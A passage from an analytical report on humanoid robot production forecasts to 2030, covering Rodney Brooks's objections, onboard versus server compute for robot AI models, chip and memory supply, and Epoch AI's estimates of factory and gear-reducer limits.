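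In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks doubts that more video will make robots dexterous, because video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people rely on them constantly when they handle things. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and accompanying posts, he stands by his prediction that dexterous robot hands will not be generally available before 2030, and hopes they will be by 2040.

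Robot makers can reply that they now record touch with gloves and that human data raised Figure's success rate in homes from 9% to 56%. They can also reply that robots can do many jobs without dexterous hands, since the Longcheer robots handled tablets almost without error. The second reply is stronger, at least for 2030, but humanoids without dexterous hands are limited to simpler jobs than the highest forecasts require.

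Brooks argues that walking robots are a safety risk because they have to keep putting energy into their balance, and that energy can hurt somebody if the robot falls or stumbles. The danger grows quickly with size, because a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Google says its planning model can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop. That should prevent many collisions, but a two-legged robot still has to balance after it stops.

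Brooks expects makers to replace legs with wheels and keep calling the machines humanoids. Parada argues for the human form because people built the world for their own movements, with tight, cluttered spaces where a robot has to reach, bend and balance. That argument is convincing for homes and stairs but less so for factories, which mostly have flat floors. The G2 at Longcheer rolls on wheels, and Carscoops reports that General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. If Brooks is right about legs, that wouldn't make the forecasts wrong, because IDC and Counterpoint already count wheeled humanoids.

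Brooks's remaining objection is that new technology spreads slowly. He argues that software typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, and that hardware takes longer. He first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway in 1987 and first rode in one of Google's in 2012, yet he says Waymo, the successor to Google's project, may run only about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. The technologies that reshaped the world economy each needed more than 50 years of large-scale use to have that effect.

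Humanoid makers have some advantages over Waymo. A factory can start a robot at one workstation behind a fence, while a self-driving car must cope with a whole city from its first day. Xinhua also reports that China's national training programme aims to build the capacity to deploy around 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. And makers could sell 500,000 robots a year without reshaping the economy. They have already shipped far more humanoids than Waymo has cars in San Francisco, but mostly to customers who didn't need them to work unaided. Brooks's argument is therefore better evidence against a takeoff based on useful work than against high shipments.

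### Competition from specialised machines

Cheaper machines can already do many of the jobs that humanoids are learning. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", according to Carscoops.

Boston Dynamics makes both kinds of machine. Its Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base that unloads boxes from lorries and containers, has handled more than 50 million boxes and now handles about 800,000 a week across all customers, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). In less than a day, the Stretch fleet moves as many boxes as the parts Figure's two robots loaded at BMW in 11 months. This shows that warehouses buy robots on a large scale once the robots are reliable at a job that needs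 doing. It doesn't show that one Stretch is faster than one humanoid, because the Stretch fleet is much larger.

AgiBot accepts that conventional automation is better for fast, standardised work that never changes. It sees a market for humanoids in jobs that change often, where a specialised machine would need new tooling each time. Longcheer makes several tablet models, and AgiBot says retraining the G2 for a new one takes no more than four hours. Quick retraining is worth more to a factory the more often it changes products, so one that makes the same part for years would gain almost nothing from it.

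But a robot doesn't need a human shape to be flexible. Google's best results came from a pair of fixed arms with simple grippers, and Renault recently introduced a factory robot without a head. If buyers choose machines like these, robots could take over a good deal of factory work by 2030 without being counted as humanoids.

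## Running the robot's AI model onboard or in a datacenter

Whether a robot pays for itself depends largely on its speed, which depends partly on how quickly its AI model responds. The model can run on a chip inside the robot or on a more powerful one elsewhere, either in the same building or in a distant datacenter. In most comparisons, the model responds sooner when it runs on a server in the same building than on the robot's own chip, even counting network delay. Chip supply is unlikely to keep shipments below a million in 2030. Where the model runs matters more for where robots can work and what tasks they can do there.

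### A slow planner and a fast controller

Many robots split the work between two layers of software. A planner interprets the camera images and the instruction and decides what to do next, and a controller turns that decision into motor commands. The planner updates a few times a second and the controller hundreds of times a second, according to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

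A planner that updates five times a second has 200 milliseconds for each update. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a well-built WiFi 7 network adds less than five milliseconds, so it makes little difference whether the planner's computer is on the robot or across the hall. A controller that runs 500 times a second has only two milliseconds for each command, so a four-millisecond delay would span two commands. Network delays also vary. If a plan arrives late, the controller can keep following the previous one, but a late motor command can make a walking robot fall. The controller therefore has to stay on the robot, along with the emergency stop.

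Two kinds of AI model now produce the movements themselves. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. A world action model predicts video of what will happen next and derives the movements from it. Both are too large to run hundreds of times a second, so they send the controller a block of movements at once. If the robot uses h movements from each block and makes f movements a second, it keeps moving as long as

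network delay + time in the queue + computing time ≤ h / f

A block of 50 movements at 20 a second lasts 2.5 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to fetch the next block from a server. But the robot acts on an old picture of its surroundings, and a person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than two metres in 1.6 seconds. Long blocks therefore suit predictable work, and a robot near people also needs faster safety checks.

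Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026), in *Offload or Overload*, tested how delays in a model's answers affect a robot. They used π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, to make two small robot arms pass a roll of tape between them and put it in a box. The model took about 60 milliseconds per answer on an A100, an older datacenter processor, 144 on Nvidia's robot computer Jetson Thor, and 440 on Thor's predecessor, Orin. The arms succeeded as often with Thor as with the A100, so the A100's extra speed didn't help. They succeeded much less often with Orin, because they ran out of movements before the next answer arrived and jerked to a stop.

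Pohland and colleagues also added a varying network delay, averaging ten milliseconds each way, to a small server that had been fast enough without it. The success rate fell from 80% to 70%. If they made 20 attempts per set-up, as in their main tests, the drop is only two attempts and could be due to chance.

### Seven robots on one processor

SemiAnalysis tested how many robots one datacenter processor could serve with DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter world action model from Nvidia. It ran the model on a B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful processors. Each answer covered 1.6 seconds of motion, so the robot would stall if the next one took longer than that to arrive.

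Predicting video keeps the B300 fully busy even for one robot, and answering several requests together would save no time. The processor therefore answered them in turn. If each robot needs a new answer every τ seconds and each answer takes c seconds to compute, one processor can serve at most

N = τ / c

robots. The B300 managed seven but not eight, so each answer probably took a little over 0.2 seconds. With seven robots, the slowest 1% of answers took about 1.16 seconds or more, mostly because requests had to wait for one another. None missed the limit.

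The test assumed a network round trip of ten milliseconds, which means a server on the same site. A longer delay might not have mattered much, because an answer that took 1.16 seconds still had 0.44 seconds to spare. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (Nguyen et al., 2026) measured a round trip of about 84 milliseconds between a 5G network in Singapore and a cloud server in Mumbai, which would use up less than a fifth of the spare time. Interruptions are more dangerous than a steady delay, and a robot can briefly lose its connection when it walks from the range of one WiFi access point to the next.

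SemiAnalysis did not check whether the robots would have done their tasks well. DreamZero normally refines each prediction over several steps, but the test used only one, without the retraining that Nvidia uses to make a single step work. The instructions for the seven robots might therefore have been poor even if they arrived promptly.

The robots in the SemiAnalysis test also received new instructions infrequently. When Nvidia used DreamZero to control a robot in real time, it ran the model on two of its GB200 processors and produced new instructions about seven times a second, 11 times as often as each robot received them in the test. A job that needed new instructions every 0.8 seconds would roughly halve the number of robots per B300. Factories may also want separate models that plan long tasks, watch for danger and check whether a task has succeeded, as *ROSA* proposes, and these would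 take up more of the processor's time. Seven robots per B300 is therefore closer to an upper limit for this model than to a typical number.

Even so, DreamZero can't yet run usefully on a robot's own chip. Without the SemiAnalysis shortcuts, Pohland and colleagues measured 19.27 seconds per answer on Thor and 6.22 on an A100. Each answer covers 1.6 seconds of motion, so a robot using Thor would stand still more than 90% of the time. The shortcuts would help, but Thor has about a fourteenth of the B300's computing speed. If it took 14 times as long as the B300, each answer would still take about three seconds.

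### Power and speed

A datacenter processor of the B300's generation draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A humanoid's battery stores about two kilowatt-hours, and the whole robot uses a few hundred watts in normal motion. By Chiam and colleagues' own figures, running such a processor onboard would drain the battery in more than an hour, not in minutes as they write. The processor would still use about three-quarters of the robot's energy, and the robot would have to carry the cooling system too.

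A robot can power a Thor, which draws 40 to 130 watts, but this shortens its working day. Figure 02, the model that Figure tested at BMW, ran for about five hours on a 2.25 kilowatt-hour battery, and its two onboard processors used up to half the power, *ROSA* reports. That is about 450 watts in total, with up to 225 for the processors. Replacing the processors with a 25-watt board that only handled the cameras and the wireless link could have extended the runtime to about nine hours, enough for a whole shift, while replacing them with a Thor at full power could have extended it to a little over six.

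Moving the computing off the robot extends battery life more for light robots. Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, uses only 30 watts for its sensors and motors, so Pohland and colleagues estimate that moving the computing elsewhere would add several hours to its battery life. A humanoid's legs use far more energy, and moving the computing to a server doesn't reduce that.

Thor also reads its memory more slowly, at 273 gigabytes a second, compared with about 8,000 for Nvidia's B100, a datacenter processor made with the same generation of technology. Memory speed matters because many VLAs refine each block of movements in several steps and have to reread the parameters that produce movements at every step. For parts of a model that process little data at a time, memory limits speed more than arithmetic does.

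### Measured and modelled comparisons

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) compared onboard chips with a server on the factory site. The study ran four small VLAs on a Thor limited to 70 watts and on two types of server processor, then added a modelled WiFi 7 delay to the server's times. Even with this delay, the server returned answers up to about three times sooner than Thor. Thor runs below full speed at 70 watts, so giving it more power would narrow the gap.

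They then used Thor's response time, between 50 and 156 milliseconds depending on the VLA, as the server's deadline. Each simulated robot requested a new block twice a second. One RTX 6000 Pro, a server processor that costs about $16,000, met the deadline at least 98% of the time while serving 20 robots on average. That is more than SemiAnalysis's seven because these VLAs are much smaller than DreamZero and a processor can process several requests together.

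Twenty Thors would cost $110,000 at the study's price of $5,500 each, nearly seven times as much as the one server processor. The comparison leaves out the rest of the server, the network and the simpler computer that each robot still needs. One server processor costs about as much as three Thors, so a customer with one or two robots would save nothing. With 24 robots per model, rented cloud processors met the deadline about 18 to 24% less often than the on-site server.

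#### VLA-Perf

The network delays in that study come from VLA-Perf, a mathematical model that Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, built to predict response times without running any robots. For each operation in a VLA, it estimates the computing time as

T = max(F / P, W / B)

where F is the number of calculations, P the chip's peak speed, W the amount of data it has to read and B its memory bandwidth. The slower of the two processes sets the time.

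In π0, the predecessor of π0.5, the part that produces movements has about 0.3 billion parameters of two bytes each, or 0.6 gigabytes. It refines each block ten times, so the chip reads about six gigabytes. That takes Thor 22 milliseconds and a B100 less than one. VLA-Perf's own figures for this part, which include some other data, are 26 and 0.9 milliseconds. Adding the rest of the model and the network gives these totals:

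| Where π0 runs | Connection | Time per answer | Answers per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor, on the robot | none | 53 ms | 19 |
| B100, on site | WiFi 7 | 8 ms | 120 |
| B100, in a nearby datacenter | wired | 23 ms | 43 |
| B100, on site | 5G | 28 ms | 36 |
| B100, on site | 4G | 73 ms | 14 |
| B100, in a distant datacenter | 4G | 273 ms | 4 |

Thor beats the server only when the connection is as slow as 4G or the datacenter is far away. Its disadvantage grows with the size of the model. For a hypothetical VLA of 16.7 billion parameters, VLA-Perf predicts two answers a second on Thor and 40 on a B100. An 81-billion-parameter version doesn't fit in Thor's memory, while a B100 could still give almost ten answers a second. According to SemiAnalysis, most leading robot models today have between 5 and 14 billion parameters, so Thor's limits with larger models matter mainly if robot models grow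 as language models have.

VLA-Perf assumes ideal software. On one desktop processor, well-tuned software reached 73 to 83% of the predicted speed. The overestimate seems larger for Thor, on which Adamopoulos and colleagues measured 156 milliseconds for π0 at 70 watts, about three times the predicted time. The table therefore probably overstates the onboard chip's speed.

Splitting a VLA between server and robot usually combines the disadvantages of running it entirely on either one. The robot would have to download a large intermediate result, which would take about 44 milliseconds over WiFi 7, before it could work out the movements. This problem doesn't arise with a separate planner, which sends only a short instruction, or with a server that sends a finished block of movements.

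#### VLA-HWBench

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured 18 published VLAs on a real Thor. With their standard software, the models took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds per answer. One model was tested in two versions, making 19 set-ups, and ten of these produced movements fast enough to keep up with a simulated arm that used 20 a second. The number of parameters explained little of the difference in speed. Models that refined a whole block of movements in a few steps were fast, while those that wrote out movements piece by piece, as a chatbot writes text, were slow.

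Better software cut π0.5's response time on Thor from 318 to 44 milliseconds, a larger gain than the threefold advantage that Adamopoulos and colleagues found for a server. Part of the gain came from storing the model's parameters less precisely, which slightly changed the movements it produced. The benchmark measured only speed, so it does not show whether a robot would still complete its tasks. The fastest software worked for only two of the 18 models.

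The result shows that onboard chips are fast enough for some current VLAs, so the servers' remaining lead matters less. Servers keep a lead because they can use many of the same methods, and it still matters for larger models and finer handwork. *Enabling the Robotic Revolution* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that smooth, responsive handling by humanoids needs substantially more computing speed, memory bandwidth and energy efficiency than current systems provide.

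Nvidia researchers wrote or co-wrote several of the studies that favour servers, including *ROSA* and VLA-Perf. Nvidia sells chips for both robots and datacenters but earns a higher margin on the datacenter chips, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion. Adamopoulos and colleagues, who work at a Max Planck institute, also favour on-site servers, and their measurements are stronger evidence than Nvidia's predictions.

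#### Slow planners over real networks

When the planner is slow, the server's location has little effect on the total delay. In *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026) streamed video from a Unitree G1 to a model that answered questions about what the robot saw. An answer took 1,600 milliseconds from a nearby server and 1,685 from the cloud. On the nearby server, generating the answer took more than 85% of that time. The servers used different hardware, so even this small difference may not come from the network.

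Yet and colleagues tested a faster planner that used video from a G1's camera to choose whether the robot should go forward, turn or stop. The best versions on a nearby server answered within half a second about 99% of the time. In the cloud, the best version did so only 33% of the time, but every answer arrived within a second. A small onboard computer, the Jetson Orin NX, needed about five seconds. It is much weaker than Thor, so this result applies more to cheap robots than to the best ones.

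### The case for onboard compute

A robot that depends on a server stops working when the connection fails. In the SemiAnalysis set-up, it runs out of instructions within 1.6 seconds and then has to stop safely. A factory can reduce the risk with more access points and a backup server, but a robot in a lift, on a building site or in the street can't rely on either.

Video takes up a lot of network capacity too. The three cameras in Pohland and colleagues' tape experiment needed about 100 megabits a second to send video without loss of quality. Twenty robots with the same cameras would fill the two gigabits a second that VLA-Perf allows for uploads over WiFi 7. Compressing the video cut the traffic to 6.5–12 megabits a second per robot, but the arms then made more mistakes.

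Homes are the hardest case for servers because a family with one robot has nobody to share a server with. The practical choices are therefore an onboard chip or the cloud. Using the cloud requires a fast, steady upload connection and means sending video from inside the home to a company's computers. Xu et al. and Ahmad et al. both give privacy as a reason to process images close to the robot.

Figure runs its Helix model entirely onboard, which is consistent with its tests in unfamiliar homes. Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 model on a datacenter processor outside the robot. Chiam and colleagues expect both approaches to survive. They think robots with narrow jobs can use small onboard models, while robots with varied jobs will send the heavy computation to servers and keep a small onboard model for control and safety.

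Onboard chips are also improving. NVIDIA (2025) states that its Thor chip has 7.5 times the AI computing speed of Orin, and lists Figure, Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics among the early adopters. Another 7.5-fold improvement would bring an onboard chip to about half the speed of today's B300, enough to run DreamZero for one robot with the SemiAnalysis shortcuts, although the leading models may be larger by then.

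### Chip and memory supply

Making a million Thor-sized chips would take only about 10,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, according to Chiam and colleagues. That is about 100 usable chips per wafer. They consider this negligible compared with datacenter processor production, and expect supply to tighten only when robots need tens of millions of chips a year, well after 2030.

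Servers would not strain supply much either. If makers shipped the 890,000 robots that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2030 and every seven shared a B300 processor, they would need about 127,000 processors. If 20 robots shared each processor, using the smaller VLAs that Adamopoulos and colleagues tested, the total would fall to about 45,000. Chiam and colleagues estimate that at seven robots per processor, a shared server uses about as much silicon per robot as an onboard chip.

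Those totals cover only the robots shipped in 2030, but robots shipped earlier need processors too. Goldman's yearly forecasts from 2025 to 2030 add up to about 1.9 million robots, which would need about 270,000 processors if they all used DreamZero at the same time. The real number would be lower, because robots that perform fixed routines don't need a large model and some others would run their models onboard.

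Robot makers still have to compete with datacenters for production capacity. Thor is made on the same TSMC process as Nvidia's Blackwell datacenter processors, on which Nvidia earns more, whereas Orin was made on an older Samsung process that datacenter processors did not use. Nvidia therefore has little reason to favour robot makers when capacity is short. Bank of America has warned that access to American processors is a more serious risk for Chinese robot makers than wafer supply.

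A shortage of simpler chips could also stop production. A humanoid contains between 1,000 and 2,000 chips, according to *How Many Chips Does It Take to Build a Humanoid Robot?* (Xiao, 2026). Most of them do small jobs such as reading sensors and driving motors, but a maker can't finish a robot if one is missing.

#### Memory prices

Memory is in shorter supply than processors. The top Thor module has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 890,000 modules would need about 114 million gigabytes, as much as 14 million phones with eight gigabytes each. Robot makers could probably buy that much, but they would have to outbid datacenters and phone makers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a shared server uses less memory per robot than onboard modules once it serves more than about five robots.

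The memory shortage is already raising costs. In July 2026 Nvidia raised the price of its top Jetson module, the T5000, from $2,999 to $4,999 for orders of at least 1,000, and the price of the smaller T4000 from $1,999 to $2,999, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. Nvidia gave no reason for these increases, but it blamed memory supply for a price rise on its DGX Spark workstation, which has the same amount and type of memory as the T5000, heise online's *AI Workstation Nvidia DGX Spark* reports. Nvidia is also retiring several older Jetson modules early because the type of memory they use has become scarce and expensive, according to CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026).

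Makers can respond by using less memory. Nvidia plans to sell two cheaper modules, the T3000 and T2000, from the start of 2027, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules*. The T3000 has 32 gigabytes of memory but reads it as fast as the T5000 does, according to Connect Tech, which sells Jetson-based computers. It should therefore produce movements nearly as quickly with a small VLA, which needs about ten gigabytes. But it could not hold the full set of models for mapping, planning, navigation and handling that Pohland and colleagues tested, which needed about 50 gigabytes.

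#### Chip cost per robot

Goldman estimates that the chips in each robot cost $3,000 to $6,000 or more. 龙 lists the three parts of that estimate: $1,500 to $4,000 or more for the computing module, $750 to $1,050 for the chips that handle sensor signals and power, and $600 to $800 for storage. The T5000 alone now costs more than $4,000, although Goldman's "or more" allows for a higher computing cost.

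STMicroelectronics, in *Humanoid robots* (2026), estimates that a typical humanoid contains about $600 of the kinds of chip it could supply, for sensing, control, motors, connections and power. This figure excludes the main processor, so the best comparison is Goldman's $750 to $1,050, which is fairly close. Most of the uncertainty about chip costs therefore comes from the choice of computing module.

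The $2,000 rise in the T5000's price adds 5% to the cost of a $40,000 robot. Under the earlier payback assumptions for China, the robot then takes about five weeks longer to pay for itself if it works as fast as a person, and almost five months longer if it works half as fast. The rise matters more to Goldman's forecast for 2035, which assumes an average robot price of about $21,300. If the T5000 still cost $4,999 in 2035, it would make up almost a quarter of that price.

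### What compute changes in the 2030 forecasts

Processors and memory are unlikely to limit how many robots makers can build by 2030, unless trade rules cut Chinese makers off from these parts. Limits on where robots can work and what they can do reduce demand rather than supply. A robot works more slowly if it has to wait for its model's output, which lengthens its payback period. If the most capable models run only on servers, a customer also needs a good network and enough robots to spread the cost across.

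Factories and warehouses can meet those conditions most easily because they can install their own servers, and large sites can keep dozens of robots busy. Goldman and Bank of America expect most robots sold in 2030 to go to businesses, so the need for servers should lower their forecasts for that year only slightly. Shops and pharmacies with one or two robots would have to use onboard chips or the cloud. Forecasts that depend on household sales are most at risk of being too high, such as the Metaculus forecast of 3.47 million household humanoids sold by the end of 2030. Goldman's forecast for 2035 is also at risk, unless other markets grow enough to make up for weak household sales.

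None of the shipment forecasts covered so far has a published term for computing speed, network delay or the share of workplaces with a suitable connection. Where computing appears, it is usually a result of the forecast. Goldman estimates how much chipmakers could earn from the robots it expects makers to ship. *Humanoid Robots 2026*, from the market research firm Yole Group, forecasts revenue from the robots' processors and memory up to 2035. Roland Berger treats computing and connectivity as one segment of the parts market. Bank of America comes closer to using computing as an input, because its forecast relies on cheaper parts. However, the $1,700 it allows for the control system in 2030 is about a third of what a T5000 costs today.

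## Epoch AI on how fast factories and parts could scale

Chips are unlikely to limit humanoid robot production by 2030, but factories and mechanical parts might. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world could build if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs. If that happened at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

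Denain and Rivière's forecast is conditional on a stated event, and they do not estimate how likely that event is. They assume that customers would then buy every robot makers could build, while the banks try to predict how many robots customers will want. The report is therefore most useful for checking whether a lack of supply would keep the higher forecasts from coming true.

### The trend so far

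Denain and Rivière estimate that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had doubled every six months since 2022. At that pace, output would reach about 16 million in 2030, and they calculate roughly 75 million for 2031.

Epoch AI distrusts this trend for two reasons. First, output grows more easily from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Second, most customers bought humanoids for research or marketing, so past growth is a poor guide to demand for robots that do useful work. Epoch AI still gives the trend some weight, because makers have hardly begun to automate their production lines and could speed up once demand justifies the expense.

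Epoch AI considers four-legged robots a better guide because customers already use them for inspection and security. Makers built about 81,000 in 2025, and output was doubling every ten months. If humanoid shipments grew at that pace from the 54,000 likely in 2026, they would reach about 1.5 million in 2030. Growth can become much slower in a mature market. Makers build about 570,000 industrial robot arms a year, and at the recent pace, output takes eight years to double.

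Humanoid growth may already be slowing a little. A six-month doubling time would have meant 64,000 robots in 2026. The likely total of 54,000 corresponds to a doubling time of about seven months.

### Wars and other demand shocks

To estimate how much a sudden surge in demand could speed up production, Denain and Rivière looked at wars. They compared the annual multiplier of output before and after each surge. The last column shows the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

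| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

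Epoch AI considers accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2 the most relevant to robots. That range leaves out rubber, which started from almost nothing and still took four years to become a large industry. It also leaves out drones, the product most like a robot. However, the drone case deserves little weight, because its multiplier of 1.32 is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's own account of drone makers going from small workshops to more than two million drones a year.

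For humanoids, they assume that the doubling time lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when makers are producing at a rate of 200,000 a year. A nine-month doubling time is an annual multiplier of 2^(12/9), or 2.52. If the surge multiplies that by a, the yearly rate three years later is

N = 200,000 × (2.52 × a)^3

The result is 8.8 million with a = 1.4 and 34 million with a = 2.2. Denain and Rivière give the range as roughly 10 to 30 million.

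The starting rate of 200,000 is realistic. By Counterpoint's count, makers shipped humanoids at a rate of about 65,000 a year in the third quarter of 2026, so shipments would have to double about every ten months to reach that rate.

The assumed growth rate is more doubtful. With no surge (a = 1), the formula still gives 3.2 million robots a year, almost three times Bank of America's forecast for 2030, so the high result comes largely from the trend that Denain and Rivière distrust. If shipments instead grew by a factor of 1.8 a year after 2026, as IDC's and Omdia's forecasts require, they would reach about 97,000 in 2027, and the same accelerations would then produce 1.6 to 6 million a year by 2030.

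It is also unclear whether a surge in demand for robots would resemble a war. Governments at war can order car factories to build tanks, but robot makers can't order them to build robots. However, a robot that could replace most manual workers might be worth far more to buyers than any product in the table, so companies would have a stronger reason to remove every obstacle. Denain and Rivière are unsure which difference matters more.

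### Building the factories

Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take 6 to 9 months if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, but converting a car plant can take only 6 to 10 months. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant to electric cars.

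Tesla converted its Fremont car line to Optimus even faster, in less than six months. Workers stripped the line in 46 days after car production ended in May 2026, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *特斯拉46天火速拆除Model S/X產線 弗里蒙特工廠全面轉型迎接Optimus機器人生產* (2026). The Chinese news service Cailian Press reported in July that the new equipment includes dozens of smaller lines for actuators, batteries and other parts. Owens reports that Tesla was making robots there by late October.

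The building times that Denain and Rivière give run only until production starts, so a new factory could contribute little for some time after it opens. In August, Tesla's output was still about 2% of the million robots a year it eventually wants from Fremont. Musk had warned in July that early output would be very slow because everything about the product was new, including about 10,000 unique parts.

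Denain and Rivière also estimate that making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, equivalent to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They base this on Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot factory in Oregon, which the company says will make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will manage 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot, which is close to the 0.1 vehicles per square foot of a car plant. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

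The estimate of how many workers the factories would need could be far too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its Oregon factory, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean almost 800,000 workers for ten million robots. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, as Denain and Rivière argue. But Agility's factory has so far made at most a few hundred humanoids a year, so its planned output and staffing are untested.

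### The shortage of reducers

A new factory also needs parts, and reducers are likely to run short first. These gearboxes lower a motor's speed to increase its turning force, so a small motor can lift a heavy arm or leg. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them.

If Q is the world's yearly output of a part and k is the number in each robot, that output is enough for at most

N = Q / k

robots a year. The part with the lowest result sets the limit. Denain and Rivière count three main types of reducer.

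| Type of reducer | Typical use | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other joints that carry weight | about 3 million | 6 | 500,000 humanoids |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | about 2 million | 4 | 500,000 humanoids |
| Strain wave (harmonic) | Wrists and fingers | about 12 million | 12 (implied) | 1 million humanoids |

The limit is therefore about 500,000 humanoids a year, some 30 times output in 2025. By comparison, there are enough torque sensors and precise position sensors for 1.25 million humanoids a year, enough planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not limit production even at much higher volumes.

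The calculation assumes that humanoid makers get every reducer in the world, but makers of industrial robots and other machines will keep buying them. If humanoid makers got only half, the limit would fall to 250,000 robots. The limit could also be higher, because designers have some choice of gearbox. If any type could go in any joint, the 17 million reducers would be enough for about 770,000 robots with 22 each.

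The worldwide count of 12 million strain wave reducers may be too high. Makers shipped only 1.4 million for robots in China in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30*. The two figures can both be right, but if world output were below six million, strain wave reducers would become the tightest limit.

#### Redoing the sum for dexterous hands

The robot in this calculation has fairly simple hands. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its newest hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. Denain and Rivière put the newest hands at roughly 50 actuators each, or 100 per robot. The table assumes each finger actuator needs one strain wave reducer, in addition to the 12 reducers elsewhere in the robot.

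| Hands | Strain wave reducers per robot | Humanoids a year at current output | Humanoids a year if output quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 12 | 500,000 | 2 million |
| 50 actuators in both hands | 62 | 194,000 | 774,000 |
| 100 actuators in both hands | 112 | 107,000 | 429,000 |

(For simple hands, planetary and cycloidal reducers set the limit.)

If humanoids have dexterous hands, the world could build between a fifth and two-fifths as many. The number might be even lower at first, because finger joints need much smaller reducers than existing factories mostly make.

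Denain and Rivière doubt that this would slow production much, since robots with simple hands can do a lot of warehouse work and light manufacturing. Physical Intelligence, for instance, has used better software to do precise tasks with plain grippers. Their argument is good for several hundred thousand robots a year but weaker for ten million, because their scenario begins with robots that can do most manual jobs, and many of those jobs probably need good hands. Demand for robots with simple hands may be too small to keep 20 huge factories busy, while making dexterous hands would cause reducers to run short sooner.

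#### How quickly suppliers can expand

Even without a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière expect output of reducers to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million simple humanoids. After a surge, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million. Reducers need to be accurate to within micrometres, but unlike computer chips, they can be made without a clean room. Chinese suppliers also accept low profits, invest heavily and work close to the robot makers.

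Recent expansion supports the fourfold estimate. Laifual, China's second-largest maker of harmonic reducers for robots, could produce 39,600 a month at the end of 2025 and 64,800 a month in July 2026. In its half-year results, Laifual (2026) set a target of 80,000 a month by the end of the year, double its capacity at the end of 2025. It was using 95% of its capacity and had orders for more than 400,000 reducers, about six months of production.

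Expanding reducer production is also inexpensive. Laifual planned to spend about HK$600 million ($78 million) from its share sale on new production facilities, including lines for another 800,000 reducers a year, which is no more than about $100 per reducer of yearly capacity. At that rate, enough capacity for another 500,000 humanoids a year, with 22 reducers each, would cost around $1.1 billion. That is small compared with the $15 billion that Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese humanoid market to be worth in 2030.

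Time is a bigger problem than money. Gasgoo reports that a company new to harmonic reducers needs at least three to five years to reach stable mass production. Existing suppliers would therefore have to provide most of the increase before 2030. Laifual is still developing high-precision planetary reducers, one of the two types that set the 500,000 limit. At a forum on robot parts in Beijing in August 2026, Schaeffler's head in China said makers still produce one type of reducer by slow machining. His company has switched to stamping it. He added that assembling a single joint takes dozens of bolts.

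China Insights Consultancy expects shipments of harmonic reducers for robots in China to rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030, according to Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). Humanoids would take 82% of them, up from 11%. A humanoid usually needs 14 to 20 reducers, so the forecast implies 850,000 to 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, about the same as Goldman Sachs and Bank of America forecast. The 2025 share works out to about ten reducers for each humanoid shipped, because many were small models that need fewer. A shift to full-size working robots will therefore raise demand for reducers faster than humanoid shipments grow.

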